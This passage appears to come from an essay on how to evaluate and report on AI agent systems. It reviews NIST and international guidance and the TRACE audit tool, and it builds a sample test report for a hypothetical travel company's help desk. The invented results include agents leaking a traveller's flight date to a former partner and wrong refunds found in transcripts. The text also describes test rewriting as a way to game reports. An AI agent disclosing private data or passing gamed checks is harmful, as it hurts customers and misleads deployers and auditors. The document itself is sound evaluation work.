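In January 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft covers language models and agent systems and is meant for readers including companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's section on reporting asks evaluators to share details and data, to consider giving results for individual test items as well as totals, and to qualify their claims. It also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

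In a comment from the group behind the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, Princeton University asks NIST to go further. It recommends reporting how much each task's result varies between runs, how severe the failures were and what the worst outcome was. It also recommends that claims distinguish products that assist a person from products that act alone, since an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist but not to act alone. For the travel company, this distinction corresponds to whether approval is on or off. Half of the configurations in its array have approval off, and their failures reach customers directly, so the report should give the two groups' results separately.

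NIST followed in August 2026 with another draft, NIST AI 200-2, for organisations that want to build their own assessments. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method meant to adapt to almost any AI system, including agents. This flexibility suits a product like the help desk, but it also means that two companies can follow the method and produce results that nobody can compare.

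Guidance from an international group of government institutes is more specific about what to record, but less specific about agents. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators to define exactly what they measure, state the scope and acknowledge what they have excluded. It also advises them to check software grading against human judgments on a representative sample, and to record each change they make to prompts or scoring rules during the evaluation, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

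The document places agent evaluations outside its scope, although it notes that many of the practices apply to them too. The network's members are still working on agent evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they discussed open questions from their own attempts to evaluate agents when they met in Seoul in July 2026.

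In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a code of practice to show they meet their legal duties. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code's appendix on model evaluations requires evidence of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in real use. This part of the code concerns the suppliers of models A to D. Good evidence about a model is useful to the travel company, but it was gathered without the company's prompts, tools and delegation patterns.

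Companies that work with agents have asked for more uniform tests. A standard depth of evaluation was among the most frequent concrete requests in the comments NIST collected on securing agents, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Model cards, leaderboards, research papers and company blogs currently use incompatible formats and often omit details readers need to interpret a score.

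### An audit that states its configuration

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026), a study of how agents choose news sources, shows what a complete description can look like. It presents TRACE, a free tool for experiments on the parts of an agent system. The researcher writes down a complete baseline configuration and a set of conditions that each change some part of it. TRACE runs every condition several times, in random order so that a model update halfway through is less likely to affect one condition more than another.

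Hagar used it to test whether stored notes about a user change the sources that an agent cites on the 2026 US midterm elections. The paper states:

| Part | What the agents ran with |
|---|---|
| Harness | Pi, an open-source harness, fixed at release 0.85.1, with automatic loading of local files switched off |
| Models | six, from OpenAI and Anthropic, all at medium reasoning effort |
| System prompt | one short text, printed in full |
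| Tools | a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for a question, and a tool that opened saved copies of them |
| Memory | none, or one of nine short notes, placed just before the question |
| Session | a fresh one for every question |
| Runs | ten for each combination of model, memory and question, 3,000 in all |

For each model, TRACE also records the name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported. A mismatch would reveal some model replacements, but not those where the provider keeps the old name. The log contains everything the harness sent to the model, so a reader can check whether a note reached it.

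The experiment ran all 60 combinations of six models and ten memory conditions, with one prompt, one set of tools and one harness. Hagar makes no claim beyond these configurations, and says that TRACE is not meant to reproduce commercial products.

The results also show that a single listed value can cover conditions with very different effects. A note that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk had no detectable effect on average, while a note that the user distrusts the mainstream media raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that cited a misleading article from 24% to 54%. The travel company's table lists only "memory on", so both notes would count as the same value. The company should at least record what the memory contained in each test, and preferably split the value in two, for instance into "on, nothing relevant stored" and "on, with a note about permissions".

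OpenAI's three models never cited a misleading article in their 1,500 runs. If the runs were independent, that would put the rate below 0.2%. But the runs repeat five questions, each with the same ten articles, so that 0.2% limit applies to those questions and is weak evidence about other questions.

### A completed report for the travel company

The form below combines these elements. Its test results are invented, but the counts of settings, pairs and runs follow from the running example. Configuration 13, most of whose settings the array left free, uses prompt 1, refund tools, three roles and handoffs, with memory and approval on.

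| Entry | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Claims | Every allowed pair of values ran. 300 random sessions showed no failure. The designed tests found one serious fault, which is still open. |
| Date and versions | 9–20 November 2026. Help desk release 12; models A–D with the names requested and the names returned; the full text of prompts 1–3; release numbers of the harness and tools. |
| Settings | Eight settings with 24 values. The harness blocks refund tools without approval, which leaves 4,320 configurations. |
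| Exclusions | Other levels of reasoning effort; different models for different specialists; languages other than English; tool outages. |
| Authors of the inventory | Two testers. A customer-service manager who wrote no tests compared it with the October logs. |
| Criterion | A pair counts if the running system reported both values and the conversation reached a final reply. Tools and delegations count only with real models. |
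| Coverage of settings | Pairs: 249 of 249. Triples: 769 of 1,457 (53%). |
| Coverage of scenarios | Requests to change someone else's booking: 101 of 101 pairs of conditions, in 16 scenarios. |
| Coverage inside configuration 13 | Agents: 4 of 4. Allowed tools: 5 of 5. Delegations: 5 of 6. Restrictions probed: 5 of 7. Other configurations not measured. |
| Items not covered | The complaints specialist handing a customer back; the coordinator or the complaints specialist under pressure to issue a refund; 688 triples, in an attached list. |
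| Runs | 29 of each scenario in each of 16 configurations, 7,424 in all. One of each random session. |
| Oracle | A program compares the database with the expected result, and a language model looks for disclosed personal data. They missed 4 of 40 planted failures and raised 8 false alarms in 160 acceptable conversations. |
| Human approval | A script approved every refund. |
| Failures | In configuration 10, the agents told a former partner the traveller's flight date in 4 of 29 runs of one scenario. Elsewhere, 61 needless transfers to an employee. |
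| Share of real use | The 16 configurations carried 31% of October's sessions. Requests to change someone else's booking made up 2%. The random sessions came from all configurations in use. |
| The claims lapse if | a listed version or a returned model name changes; a tool description or the refund limit changes; any type of request doubles its share; or on 28 February 2027. |

The two kinds of test support different claims. The 7,424 designed runs cover every pair of settings, but they test requests that make up 2% of sessions. The 300 random sessions represent ordinary use but would probably miss the fault in configuration 10. A company that left out either set of results would mislead readers, and the two omissions would mislead them in opposite directions.

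The failures need their own entry because an average would hide the serious one. Of the 7,424 designed runs, 65 (0.9%) failed, but configuration 10 failed 14% of the time in the scenario with the former partner. That fault is a breach of privacy, and counting it together with needless transfers would treat it as equal to the short wait a transfer causes.

The oracle's errors affect the claim about random sessions. With no failure in 300 sessions, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.0%, but an oracle that misses a tenth of failures raises it to 1.1%. With four misses in 40, the true miss rate could be as high as 21%, which would raise the limit to 1.3%. This correction is small, but it would be large for an oracle that misses half of the failures, and readers can't make it unless the report gives the oracle's miss rate.

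Measuring that rate is harder than the international guidance suggests. A representative sample of 200 conversations from a product that fails 1% of the time will contain about two failures. The sample is large enough to estimate the false alarm rate, but two failures are too few to estimate the miss rate. The travel company therefore had an employee write 40 failures into the recordings. Planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones, so the true miss rate could be higher than the measured one.

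The expected answers can also be wrong. Princeton University researchers reported grading errors in a widely used customer-service benchmark. When they kept only tasks with verified answers, nearly all agents scored better at predicting their own success, because the faulty answers had made correct agents look overconfident.

The entry on human approval is easy to overlook. In a test, a person or a script has to stand in for the employee who approves refunds. A script that approves everything is the cautious choice because it shows what the agents would do if nobody paid attention. If attentive testers had reviewed the refunds instead, the figures would depend on the testers' care as well as the agents' behavior, and they would hold only for deployers whose employees are equally careful.

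### The case against publishing such a report

The most obvious objection is cost. *AgentAssay* gives prices from three cents for a simple run to $15 for a complex one, so the 7,424 designed runs would cost between about $220 and $111,000. The form itself adds little to this, because the harness already logs most of the entries and reading 200 conversations at five minutes each takes about 17 hours. The form also doesn't require 29 runs of each scenario in each configuration. A company that can afford only one of each makes 256 runs and enters "1" on the form, and readers can judge how strong that evidence is.

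The need for repeated testing is a stronger objection. Every new model or prompt makes some of the coverage claims out of date, and a small company may not keep up. If its help desk only answers questions about baggage and can't change anything, it may be reasonable to expect only a list of the tested configurations and their versions.

A company can also manipulate the report. It can leave a weak model out of the inventory, choose the easiest criterion, or rewrite a failing test until it passes. Readers can detect the first two if the report states what was excluded and who compiled the inventory. They can detect rewritten tests only if the company finalizes its list of tests before the first run and records every later change, as the international guidance recommends.

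The same problem can also arise in a subtler form, without bad intentions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading draws evaluators towards qualities that a machine can score easily. A program can check whether a seat changed, but not whether a complaint got a fair hearing, so the inventory may gradually fill with items like seat changes.

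No form can stop a company from leaving out failed runs, so someone else has to rerun a few tests or read the transcripts. Transcripts also reveal problems that final accuracy scores alone do not. When the Princeton University group had a language model check full transcripts of customer-service tests against a list of rules, wrong charges and wrong refunds were the most common violation in every model. Transcripts of real sessions contain customers' personal data, though, so the travel company could publish only those with simulated customers and would have to show the others to an auditor in confidence.

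Critics may also object that a detailed report reassures people too much. "249 of 249" looks more scientific than "we tried the main cases", and a busy buyer may copy the 100% into a comparison table and ignore the rest. The company can reduce this risk by putting the open fault in the first entry, printing the 53% for triples directly after the figure for pairs, and not calculating a total, but it can't control what others quote. Without the report, the same buyer would probably compare benchmark success rates, which contain even less information about the configuration on offer.

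The most serious objection to listing items not covered is that a dishonest customer can learn from the entry that nobody has checked how the complaints specialist responds to pressure to issue a refund. But *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, 2026) points out that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinise. And a deployer who doesn't know about the gap can't protect against it, for instance by not letting the complaints specialist handle refunds.

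The travel company could publish the counts and give the names of the missing items only to deployers and auditors, who need them. It should hold back the details of the fault in configuration 10 until it has a fix, but tell the affected deployers at once, so that they can switch to another configuration. It would be better to test the two untested restrictions, which would take at most 20 minutes, with up to five attempts each and two minutes a run.
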